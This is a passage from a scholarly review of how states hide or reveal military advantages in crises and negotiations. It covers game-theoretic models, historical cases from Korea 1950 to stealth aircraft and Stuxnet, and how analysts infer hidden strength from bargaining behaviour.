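Schelling had found China's secrecy hard to explain, since entering early and openly might have persuaded the UN forces to stop. Slantchev answers that showing the army would have exposed it to American air power and given Washington a reason to prepare for a bigger war. If the Americans were going to advance anyway, China was better off with surprise.

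Slantchev rejects two rival explanations, Richard Ned Lebow's view that the Chinese threat was credible and Washington wrongly dismissed it, and Chen Jian's view that China was eager to fight. Cohen (1988), in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, offers another, blaming flawed analysis more than any one person. MacArthur's staff followed the build-up in Manchuria fairly accurately, but they expected the Chinese to fight like the North Koreans but with worse equipment, and to break under air attack. Analysts in Washington thought China would not intervene on a large scale unless the Soviet bloc was ready for a world war.

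Cohen also has a simpler explanation for China's failure to move after Inchon, which is that North Korea's defeat caught China off guard. China had been preparing to invade Taiwan, and moving troops north took weeks. Outside observers can't easily tell an army that is not ready from one that is hiding.

Some evidence does support Slantchev. Peng Dehuai, who commanded the Chinese forces, later described a tactic of "purposely showing ourselves to be weak" to draw the enemy in. The American response to the first Chinese attack also suggests that discovery would have hurt China. Cohen recounts that Washington let MacArthur bomb the southern ends of the Yalu bridges and resumed sending infantry replacements to Korea.

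But Peng was describing how to trap an advancing army, not how to make a modest demand in negotiations. China softened its position by saying it would tolerate South Korean troops north of the parallel, but it also threatened to fight the United States. Large Chinese units began crossing the Yalu only around 13 October, a few days after American troops crossed the parallel despite the threat. Slantchev accepts that by November war may have been unavoidable. The case is better evidence that a state will give up a chance of deterrence to protect a surprise than that it will reduce its demands for that purpose.

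The case also shows the danger of treating a missing signal as proof of weakness. Slantchev adds that the deception can also mislead the state that uses it. A rival's willingness to take risks is normally some evidence of its strength, but a state that has encouraged its rival's overconfidence has to discount that evidence.

### Hiding strength when proof is free

In Slantchev's model, A cannot prove that it is strong. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that a strong A would not feign weakness if it could prove its strength. In the first example, doing so while making its demand would get A 0.75 for certain, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.66.

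A strong side can sometimes prove its strength. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, refused to surrender until he was sure that the Confederates were as strong as they claimed. They let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and he surrendered without another battle.

Lindsey asks why states would keep secrets when they could prove their strength by disclosing them. In his model, the secret is how well an alternative plan of attack would work. The uninformed side makes an offer, and the informed side accepts it, starts a war or discloses its secret. Disclosure is free and completely credible, and it always leads to a peaceful settlement.

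A simplified version in which A is either strong or weak shows why both types might still conceal their type. Attacking by a well-known route gives A a 0.4 chance of winning if B leaves the route unguarded and 0.2 if B guards it. If A is strong, it also has a secret route, with a 0.8 chance of winning if unguarded and 0.4 if guarded. If A is weak, it has no good alternative to the well-known route. B can guard only one route, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. If A discloses its type, the settlement gives it 0.4 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak.

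Suppose B thinks there is only a 10% chance that A is strong. In equilibrium, B guards the well-known route 75% of the time. A strong A always fights, because the chance of finding its secret route open makes war worth 0.65. A weak A fights about 22% of the time and otherwise discloses. It can risk war because B sometimes guards against a secret route that a weak A cannot use.

In this example, only a third of the A's that choose war are strong, so refusing to settle no longer proves strength. If B could tell which type it was fighting, it would know which route to guard, and A would do better to disclose its type.

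B could prevent the war by offering 0.35, which is enough to get a weak A to settle. A strong A could then no longer hide among weak ones and would disclose its strength. But B would also give 0.35 to many weak opponents that would otherwise have settled for 0.2. With these numbers, the offer is worthwhile only if B puts the chance that A is strong above about 21%.

Lindsey's example of underestimated strength is the Gulf War of 1991. The United States did not hide its troops from Iraq, but Iraq did not expect an attack through the desert west of its main defences. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait, and 3,000 to 5,000 from the western route. The United States could have warned Iraq that the desert was passable, and most of the satellite navigation receivers its forces used were commercial models. But a warning would have let Iraq defend the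 route. The case shows why secrecy was valuable, though Lindsey does not show that Iraq would have offered acceptable terms if it had known.

France gained from the opposite mistake in 1756, when Britain overestimated French strength in the Channel. Fearing an invasion, Britain kept too many ships at home, although France had no troop transports in the Channel ports. France then captured the British-held island of Minorca, but the mistake did not lead Britain to make concessions.

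Lindsey's argument works best when the defender has to choose between different threats and war would do fairly little damage. War becomes unlikely if surprise gives very little advantage, because the informed side then discloses its capability, and also if surprise gives a large advantage, because the other side then concedes enough to avoid war. The argument makes the strong assumption that disclosure always produces a settlement. Lindsey notes that a rival might instead concede for the moment, build up its forces and then demand better terms.

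### Secrecy before the crisis begins

In both of these models one side starts with a secret. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, examine where such secrets come from. Their two states start with no private information, invest in their armed forces, then bargain, and go to war if bargaining fails. Meirowitz and Sartori show for a large class of models that each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact military strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

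Uncertainty about A's forces can arise even if neither side began with any, because A may gain by departing from the level B expects. Suppose B cannot inspect A's forces but confidently expects a certain level, and always offers terms to match. A could then save money by secretly building less. But if B expected A to cut back and offered less, A might do better to build more and fight.

Meirowitz and Sartori's argument depends on arms being hard to observe. Lindsey reports that when they let states reveal their capabilities perfectly, the result was a peaceful equilibrium. Their theory explains why hidden leads might be common, but a state that keeps its rival guessing may look unpredictable rather than weak.

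A state that is still building its advantage has a stronger reason to look weak. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. Otherwise, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building anything.

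Numbers from the earlier examples illustrate the problem. A weak A wins a war with probability 0.4 and can give up 0.1 to raise this to 0.8. Each side again loses 0.1 if they fight, and they split the gains from peace equally. B gets 0.6 from a deal with a weak A, 0.2 from a deal with a strong A, and an expected 0.5 from attacking before A has finished building.

If B can see what A is doing, it attacks whenever A builds. A would then get only 0.2, compared with 0.4 for leaving its forces alone, so it does not build. If B cannot see, it attacks whenever it puts the chance that A is building above 25%. In equilibrium, A builds a quarter of the time and B attacks three quarters of the time. Because B cannot tell when A is building, three quarters of its attacks come when A is not building.

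A state in this position has good reason to avoid demands that would raise B's suspicions. That incentive is much weaker if B has no effective way to attack, and it disappears if inspectors can see everything. Once the weapon is ready, a preventive attack can no longer stop the build-up, so A gains by showing what it has, unless B could still find a way to counter it.

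## How far can a secret advantage be used before it is discovered?

If B could still counter A's advantage, A has to use it carefully, because B may notice. So far A and B have met in a single crisis, but rivals usually meet many times, and B can compare what A does each time.

### Using a secret again and again

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that later became the book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995). In their basic model, A and B play the same zero-sum game many times, and only A knows which game it is. B sees A's moves but not the payoffs.

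In one example, the game is equally likely to be either of these two. The numbers are A's payoffs.

| | Left game, B plays Left | Left game, B plays Right | Right game, B plays Left | Right game, B plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plays Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A plays Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A acts on its knowledge, it plays Top in the Left game and Bottom in the Right game. In the first round B can only guess, so A earns 1/2 on average. B can then work out from A's move which game it is in, so it plays Right in the Left game and Left in the Right game, and A earns 0 in every later round.

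A could instead ignore what it knows and choose its row by tossing a fair coin each round, so that B learns nothing. Whichever column B picks, there is a 1/2 chance that A can score there and a 1/2 chance that the coin selects the right row, so A earns 1/4 per round on average. By the third round, A has earned more on average than it would have by acting on the secret.

Using the secret only a little doesn't help for long. Suppose A plays the better row 60% of the time for one round. It earns 0.30 instead of 0.25, but B now puts a 60% chance on one of the games. If A ignores the secret from then on, it earns only 0.24 per round, so the 0.05 it gained is gone after five more rounds.

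If A knows when the series will end, it can save its secret advantage for the last round. Over ten rounds, A earns 0.5 in total by using the advantage at once, 2.5 by never using it, and 2.75 by using it only in the tenth round.

If each 1 becomes −1, A loses 1 where it used to gain 1. A can then play Bottom every time in the Left game and Top every time in the Right game. B soon learns which game it is in, but A still gets 0, the best possible result. If A ignored its knowledge and tossed a coin, it would lose 1/4 per round on average. Here A should use its secret fully from the start, because B cannot use the information to lower A's payoff.

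### The general rule

Let p be the probability that B assigns to the Left game, and let u(p) be what A earns per round if it ignores its secret. In the first example u(p) = p(1 − p), and with the minus signs u(p) = −p(1 − p).

A can reveal part of its secret by choosing some moves more often in one game than in the other. B's estimate then moves from p to p₁ with probability λ, or to p₂ with probability 1 − λ. A cannot mislead B on average, so these two estimates must average out to p. Aumann and Maschler proved that over a long series the most A can earn per round is:

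cav u(p) = the largest possible value of λu(p₁) + (1 − λ)u(p₂), where λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂ = p

This is the concavification of u, the lowest concave curve that never falls below u. It is shaped like a string stretched tightly over the graph. In the first example the graph is a hill, so the string touches it everywhere and A should reveal nothing. With the minus signs the graph is a valley, so the string runs straight from p = 0 to p = 1. A then does best by revealing everything, which moves B's estimate to 0 or 1.

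Sometimes A should reveal only part of what it knows. Another of Aumann and Maschler's examples gives B three columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First game, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second game, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second game, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The games are again equally likely. If A reveals which game they are playing, B plays column 2 in the first game and column 1 in the second, and A earns 0. If A reveals nothing, B plays column 3, where A's gains and losses average out to 0.

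But suppose A picks a row at the start and keeps to it, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in the first game and Bottom with probability 3/4 in the second. If B sees Top, it puts a 75% chance on the first game. B would then lose 3 on average by playing column 1, and 1 by playing column 2 or 3. The same happens in reverse if B sees Bottom, so A gains at least 1 per round. The feints described earlier work similarly, since a strong A that sometimes makes a modest demand leaves B partly informed.

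These games leave out an important feature of bargaining, that both sides can gain by avoiding war. They also assume that B knows which games are possible. If B has never imagined A's weapon, it may attribute A's successes to luck or some other cause, which would let A use its secret for longer.

### Waiting for high stakes

In Aumann and Maschler's model every round matters equally. In practice, a state may want to save its secret for an occasion that matters more than most. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, worked out when to risk exposing a resource, such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon, by using it.

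He illustrates the choice with a dice game in which the roll sets the stakes. The average winnings depend on how high a roll the player waits for:

| Lowest roll on which the player uses the resource | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 |
| 6 | −$3.00 |

These figures fit a game in which the player loses the amount rolled each time he waits, and wins twice the amount rolled when he finally uses the resource. A player who waits for at least a 3 wins an average of $9 and loses an average of $0.75 while waiting. A player who waits for a 6 wins $12 but loses an average of $15 while waiting.

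Britain faced this choice in the Second World War. It controlled Germany's spies in Britain and for years had them send Germany a good deal of true information, so that Germany would believe their false reports about the site of the D-Day landings. Britain had also broken German codes, and any attack based on a decoded message could have revealed this. British forces often sent a reconnaissance plane over the target first, to give the Germans another explanation. The writer Anthony Cave Brown claimed that Britain even sacrificed the city of Coventry to a German air raid to protect its codebreaking, but Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this.

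The best threshold is different in peacetime. If a secret is equally likely to leak in any year, and important occasions are many years apart, A may lose the secret before it gets a good chance to use it. Axelrod points out that this gives A a reason to use it earlier, for example to influence a rival's defence spending. He also suggests that negotiators can sometimes design staged withdrawals or arms cuts so that no stage matters much more than the others. Neither side then has an especially good moment to surprise the other.

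His model also implies that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large, because they have been watching it on occasions when it had no reason to use its best resources. Similarly, B would learn little about A's lead from years of bargaining over minor disputes if A were saving that lead for a major one.

### The same model for cyber weapons

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to software flaws that an attacker knows about and the target does not. The target may find and fix such a flaw even if the attacker never uses it, so waiting is risky too. They give each resource two properties:

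- Persistence (P) is the probability that it will still work in a year's time if the attacker does not use it now.
- Stealth (S) is the probability that it will still work in a year's time if the attacker does use it now.

Let f be the chance that the stakes reach the attacker's threshold, G the average stakes when they do, and w the value of a gain next year compared with the same gain now. The value of the resource, V, is then:

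V = f(G + wSV) + (1 − f)wPV

The first term covers years when the attacker uses the resource and the second covers years when it waits. Solving for V gives:

V = fG / [1 − wP + fw(P − S)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, P is 1 and S is 0.5. Using the resource every year makes it worth 3.5/0.55, or about 6.4. Waiting for a roll of 4 or more makes it worth 2.5/0.325, or about 7.7, which is the best the attacker can do. But if P is only 0.1 and S is 0.05, the resource will probably be useless next year whether or not the attacker uses it, so the attacker should use it at once, even if the stakes are low.

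Persistence therefore favours waiting, and Stealth favours using the resource now. Waiting is also more attractive when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. For example, if the six faces of the die stand for stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the other numbers are the same as in the first case, the attacker should wait for a stake of at least 16, which comes up only a third of the time.

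One of Axelrod and Iliev's cases is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed, so its Persistence was probably low. Its designers hid it well, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Delaying Iran's nuclear programme was also worth much more before Iran could build a weapon than afterwards. All of this favoured immediate use, which is apparently what happened.

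The model fits less well with the case in which a state used its leverage most openly in a diplomatic dispute. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, cut them off, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this leverage for a dispute that mattered more.

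China's dominance was public knowledge, though, so it was not a hidden lead. Importers had failed to take seriously the chance that China would exploit it. China also did not lose its leverage for good, since it restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States.

The cases are weak evidence for the model because Axelrod and Iliev already knew what each state had done when they estimated Stealth and Persistence. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, offer a rival model that they say accounts for four real cases with fewer hard-to-measure quantities. The estimates are also likely to change over time. Persistence falls as more people search for software flaws, which gives attackers more reason to use what they have.

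### If proof were free

A could also reveal its advantage on purpose. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if a party could prove its strength without giving anything up, others would take its silence as a sign of weakness.

Suppose A knows whether its chance of winning a war is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, while B knows only that each is equally likely. War costs each side 0.1, and they split the gain from avoiding it equally, so A's share in a deal equals B's estimate of A's chance of winning. If A stayed silent whatever its strength, B would estimate 0.6. An A with a 0.8 chance would rather prove its strength and get 0.8. B can then take silence to mean 0.4 or 0.6, which average 0.5, so an A with a 0.6 chance also does better by proving its strength. Only an A with a 0.4 chance has no reason to offer proof, so B can conclude that a silent A is weak.

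This reasoning can fail if proof also shows B how to counter the advantage. Suppose disclosure would lower the strongest type's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, and A loses 0.1 by fighting. The strongest type would get 0.6 from a deal after disclosing, but 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from keeping the secret and going to war. Under these assumptions, disclosure is worthwhile only if it lowers A's chance of winning by less than 0.1. If it lowers that chance by more, the strongest type stays silent, and B can no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness.

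B also has to know whether A has anything to reveal. If B is unsure whether A's laboratories have produced a new weapon, it can't tell whether A is hiding one or has none.

### When states reveal clandestine capabilities

Green and Long argue that states should sometimes reveal a secret capability even though disclosure reduces its military value, especially during long periods of peacetime competition. Holmes (2020), reviewing their article in *Article Review 145*, explains that an armed force needs to keep its advantage when fighting is close, whereas in a long competition a display of strength may also win over allies and unsettle a rival's partners.

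In Green and Long's theory, a state is more likely to reveal a capability under two main conditions: if it could replace that capability with another, and if its rival would have difficulty countering it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives examples of both extremes.

In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed a secret electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including the command of nuclear forces. It exploited flaws that the Soviet Union could probably have repaired fairly easily. The capability would have been very valuable in a war and hard to replace, so the United States had strong reason to keep it secret.

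In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner. The Reagan administration then released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The release revealed that the United States could listen to low-level voice traffic, but Washington had other ways of collecting intelligence. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air defence forces were powerful enough to resist an overhaul. Green and Long suggest this may be why Washington was willing to give the secret away.

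Green and Long's example of a secret that was dangerous to lose is the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. The United States was very good at this in the 1960s and said nothing, for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and Green and Long report that the United States needed years to recover even some of its former ability. Nothing in their account suggests that American diplomacy revealed the lead. Holmes adds that as Soviet missiles gained range, Soviet submarines stayed closer to home, protected by aircraft and surface ships, partly because Western methods of hunting them were improving.

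A rival may also copy what it learns. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses this risk in an exchange that includes a reply from Green and Long. The risk of a rival copying a capability is separate from the risk of it finding a counter. If an electronic attack depends on a flaw in Soviet equipment, the Soviet Union can repair the flaw but may gain little by copying the attack. A rival that learns of a better aircraft design may be able to build its own version even if it can't stop the original.

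States can reduce both risks by showing what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes recommends this for weapons such as long-range anti-ship missiles, whose range a state could reveal while keeping the technical details secret. But the less a state shows, the more a rival must take on trust. Green and Long note that a rival is likely to doubt an unsupported claim that another state has found its submarines or disabled its missiles.

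### What happened with stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, are an example of partial disclosure. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) traces the American programme from the mid-1970s. Moscow could read about it in the American press almost from the start. In June 1975 *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was funding work on an aircraft that could escape radar, and later articles described the contracts and first test flights. The articles did not explain how to build such an aircraft or how to detect one.

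On 22 August 1980 Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, announced stealth technology that "alters the military balance significantly". He was partly responding to election-year criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber. The programme would also soon need more money than the government could easily hide. Even so, the F-117 stealth aircraft entered service secretly in October 1983, and the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988, just after another presidential election.

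The United States nearly used the F-117 against Libya in 1986, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it. This fits Axelrod's advice to save a secret for higher stakes. The F-117 was no longer secret by the time it played a major part in the 1991 Gulf War. Serbian forces shot one down in 1999 and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia.

American officials had unusually good evidence that the Soviet Union could not respond quickly to stealth aircraft. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar designer, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. A US intelligence estimate in 1985 concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. Revealing that stealth worked was therefore fairly safe by Green and Long's second condition.

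The United States also seems to have fed the Soviets false details about how stealth worked. Green and Long report that in 1988 the CIA found the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat, but the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. That suggests partial disclosure did little military harm. Green and Long say stealth may have helped deterrence, but this evidence does not show that it did, or that it won the United States better terms in any negotiation.

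Mahnken counts making a rival spend money as another benefit. He reports that after the F-117 entered service, Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8% a year. The Soviet Union already gave air defence a very high priority, so it is hard to know how much of the increase stealth caused. It had earlier developed an expensive interceptor and missile to counter fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed.

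He proposes five things to consider before revealing a capability: how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how quickly the rival could counter it, how much that would cost, and how soon the owner could move on to something better. The last partly addresses the worry about copying, since a state already developing a successor loses less when a rival catches up.

A demonstration can also be dishonest. In a 1984 missile defence test, American officials illuminated the target so the interceptor could find it more easily, then announced that the interceptor had destroyed it. According to Mahnken, the test was part of a programme to deceive the Soviet Union about American progress. The Pentagon ended the deception partly because discovery would have damaged the Soviet belief in American technological superiority. A rival that knows about such tricks has reason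 to discount honest demonstrations too.

### Secrets that the negotiators do not know

All of these models treat A as a single actor that knows its own strength, but governments restrict secret programmes to small groups, and different groups know about different programmes. Green and Long say that very few American officials have a full picture of their country's clandestine capabilities, and that those who do are usually senior and very busy. One American wargamer used the phrase "magic pixie dust" to describe how organisers, even in classified war games, ask many players to trust that certain capabilities exist and will work.

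If a state's negotiators do not know about its lead, the lead can affect their behaviour only through their instructions. The officials who write those instructions may not know about it either. If an observer sees no change in how the state negotiates, the state could be carefully concealing its lead, or it could have not told its own negotiators.

Secrecy can also make a lead smaller than its owner believes. In the 1860s France developed an early machine gun, the *mitrailleuse*, so secretly that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. Mahnken concludes that the gun made very little difference in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. Secrecy can be expensive too, adding perhaps 10% to 15% to the cost of the American B-2 stealth bomber.

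### Should a state reveal its lead in a crisis?

Mahnken thinks disclosure is more effective in peacetime, because the confusion of a crisis or a war makes it problematic and a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for the conflict. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more optimistic about disclosure in a crisis. Their December 2024 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, uses a formal model to identify three situations in which revealing a secret capability can make sense.

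When a state is much stronger than its rival realises, it can reveal the hidden capability instead of moving forces or starting a fight. This works only if the rival notices and understands the capability, so the state may have to back up the display with diplomacy.

Revealing a secret capability may also make a rival reconsider when the two sides are about equally strong but the rival is taking large risks, perhaps because its leaders fear a loss at home. In the study's main example, China surrounds Taiwan with ships and aircraft, and the United States demonstrates a secret technology instead of sending more carriers and bombers.

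A state may also reveal a capability to make up for a poor performance in another war. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States would, because the war in Ukraine had lowered outside estimates of Russian strength.

The study describes its model in words and relies heavily on hypothetical crises, so it offers little evidence that such disclosures work. It also conflicts with the idea that a secret should stay hidden if the rival could easily counter it. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a capability may worsen the crisis or give the rival time to develop countermeasures.

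Their argument makes disclosure harder for an observer to interpret. A state that unveils a weapon may be much stronger than its rivals thought, or it may be trying to recover from a display of weakness. Silence is ambiguous too. Jensen and colleagues suggest that if China concluded from recent wars that American forces were weaker than it had thought, it would have little reason to reveal new technology of its own.

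## How do diplomats and analysts judge strength from negotiating behaviour?

When a government keeps its weapons secret but still negotiates, its rivals can watch what it demands, what it concedes and how long it holds out, and try to work out the least it would accept. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, includes a negotiating partner's bottom line among the things diplomats have to judge under uncertainty. A hidden capability lead would raise that bottom line, but so would several other things.

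### Why a state might stand firm

A state with ordinary forces may stand firm because it cares about the issue more than its rival does, or for reasons that have little to do with strength or resolve.

Observers sometimes attribute a show of resolve to domestic politics. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States put its forces on high alert to show the Soviet Union that it was serious. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) recounts that many Soviet leaders thought President Nixon had ordered the alert to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

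Time pressure can look like confidence too. A government that can't afford to keep its army mobilised through the winter may issue an ultimatum in the autumn only because it is running out of time.

A state that takes a firm position may also be bluffing, at least in part. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to withdraw from West Berlin. The historian Vladislav Zubok concluded that this ultimatum was "ninety percent improvisation". Khrushchev had withdrawn it by May 1959.

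Finally, a state may be wrong about its own strength. *A Theory of Wartime Negotiations*, a chapter of Eric Min's book *Words of War*, gives the example of an artist who wants at least $500 for a painting and expects to find a buyer at $1,000. The artist turns down $750, and then nobody else wants the painting. The bidder saw real firmness, but it came from the artist's mistake about what others would pay. Russia was firm for much the same reason before its war with Japan in 1904.

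### How much should a firm posture change an estimate?

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has a hidden lead. Suppose also that states with a hidden lead are firm in 60% of negotiations, and states without one are firm in 30%. In 1,000 negotiations of this kind, the analyst should expect:

| | Firm | Not firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden lead | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No hidden lead | 285 | 665 | 950 |
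| Total | 315 | 685 | 1,000 |

The rival turns out to be firm. Only 30 of the 315 firm cases involve a hidden lead, so the probability of a lead is now about 9.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table:

P(lead if firm) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.03 / 0.315 ≈ 0.095

Firmness is twice as common among states with a hidden lead as among those without one, so a rival's firmness nearly doubles the analyst's estimate of the chance that it has a lead. The estimate is still below 10% because hidden leads are rare. If the rival had been accommodating instead, the estimate would have fallen to about 3%.

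Signs from a single negotiation are rarely independent. If a cabinet crisis makes a minister reject a compromise on Monday, the same crisis probably explains the angry speech on Tuesday. Five independent signs, each twice as likely with a lead as without one, would raise the estimated chance of a lead from 5% to about 63%, but signs that share a cause would raise it less.

Knowledge of a rival's domestic politics can help an analyst detect a lead by ruling out other explanations for firmness. Suppose the analyst can exclude most of the usual reasons, and states without a lead are firm in only 10% of the cases that remain. The probability of a lead then rises to 24%.

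These percentages are invented, and real analysts have no good way to measure them. The theory does not guarantee that they differ. If strong and weak types pool, they are firm equally often, and the estimate stays at 5%.

### Signals and indices

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices, and researchers still use the distinction. As Trager (2016) summarises it in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, signals are statements or acts that a state intends others to read and can manipulate to give a particular impression. Indices are facts that the state cannot manipulate, such as the size of its population or its resources.

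Most of what a state does in a negotiation is a signal, including its demands, threats and tone. Some signals deserve belief because a weak state would lose too much by copying them, but others deserve very little. Trager cites François de Callières, a French writer on diplomacy, who advised in 1716 that a ruler should threaten an enemy only just before striking, so that the enemy would have no time to find allies. An observer who took a friendly tone as a sign of weakness would badly misjudge a ruler who followed this advice.

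An observer looking for a hidden lead would prefer an index. In arms control talks, for example, a delegation might accept inspections everywhere except at one kind of laboratory. The exception could indicate what the laboratory is working on, since the state would rather not draw attention to it. But a state that knows its rivals are watching for this can also refuse inspections at a few empty buildings.

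Observers have to decide what counts as an index, and they can be wrong. In 1950, China hid its march into Korea, even though large troop movements seemed hard to hide.

### What do the negotiators themselves know?

Secrecy within a government can keep information from its own negotiators. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, some Soviet negotiators apparently knew less about their country's weapons than the Americans did. A Soviet general reportedly asked the Americans not to discuss details of those weapons in front of the civilians on his own delegation.

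Civilians in that position could not have given away a secret Soviet advantage by seeming confident. A meeting with a head of government might reveal more, if the leader knows about the weapon and observers can read a person's confidence accurately. Researchers have tested how well observers do this in the laboratory.

Whether a lead shows in bargaining also depends on what its owner thinks the rival knows. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, finds that a state may feign weakness, much as in Slantchev's model, when it expects its rival to be ready to fight but believes the rival does not take it seriously. Sometimes the two sides then fight a war that a private message could have prevented, because the rival would have given way if it had known the truth.

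Trager's model is about resolve, but a state with a secret weapon faces the same choice. It may carry on as before if it thinks the secret is safe, but if it thinks its rival has already found out about the weapon, it has little left to protect and may press its advantage openly.

This could undermine the estimate in the Bayes example. The 60% figure might be an average of two equally large groups of states with a lead. Those that think their lead has been discovered would be firm 90% of the time, and those that think it is still secret would be firm only 30% of the time. The second group is no firmer than states with no lead, so when a state is confident that its lead is secret, a firm posture would leave the analyst's estimate at 5%.

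### How British officials read their rivals before 1914

Historical records show how officials have inferred strength from negotiating behaviour. The most systematic study, *How Perceptions of Intentions Form* (Trager, 2017), examines where British beliefs about Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia came from between 1855 and July 1914. It uses the Confidential Print, a collection of documents that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, the monarch and its own officials.

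*The Inference Dataset* (2017), an appendix to the same book, gives the coding rules. Each observation pairs a conclusion about another power with the reason for it. A French minister's remark that led an ambassador to two conclusions would count as two observations. If officials drew the same inference several times, Trager counted the first and recorded the number of repetitions. He included inferences about relative power, the use of force, alliances and territory, and about economic matters that officials thought affected security.

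About half of the inferences came from diplomatic encounters, which is a large share if bluffing in private is easy and diplomats should therefore ignore what they hear. British officials evidently thought they were learning something from these conversations.

An exchange between Russia and Germany in 1876 suggests that a private statement can change what one government expects of another. Russia asked privately what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Nobody outside the two governments heard this, so Germany would have suffered no public embarrassment by going back on it. But the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, thought the exchange had created a "new situation", and from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

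Trager argues that Germany risked its relations with Russia by giving this answer, because Russia might have responded by arming or looking for other allies. If Germany had not cared what happened to Austria, it would have had good reason to give a friendlier reply. Russia could therefore learn about German intentions from words alone, though it learned nothing new about the German army.

*Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020) raises several problems with Trager's book. Todd Hall points out that officials recorded only the evidence they noticed and thought worth mentioning, so the documents cannot show what they overlooked. Anne Sartori notes that diplomats may have written to impress their superiors or to promote a policy they already favoured. Hall also wonders how far the findings apply outside the European diplomacy of that period, whose diplomats shared clear rules and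 expectations.

Marcus Holmes objects that Trager treats resolve and intention as the same thing. By refusing to compromise with Piedmont in 1859, Austria showed that it would not give way, but not necessarily that it meant to fight, since it could have kept negotiating or looked for allies.

The figure of one half is also of limited use for studying hidden leads because it combines inferences about power, force, alliances and territory. We cannot tell from it how often British officials judged a rival's strength from its diplomacy. It also counts what officials believed, whether or not they were right.

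### Reading which issues a state gives up

Diplomats can also compare a state's behaviour on different issues. When President Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, he said "We are not now talking about Laos," although the two sides were still negotiating over that country. He wanted to convey that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, argues that a state makes its threat over one issue more believable by admitting that another matters less.

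In his numerical example, there is a 60% chance that a state would fight over each of two issues, and the chances are independent. If the state says that only the first issue is worth fighting for, its rival can be certain that this is true. If it says that both are worth fighting for, the rival's estimate of the chance that this is true rises from 36% to 69%. The rival can't be certain, because states that would fight for neither issue also say that both are worth fighting for.

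In Trager's example, the states that are firm on every issue include the ones that are bluffing. Unexplained firmness on everything may therefore be no better a clue to a secret weapon than firmness on one issue, even though a better army should make a state readier to fight over many issues at once.

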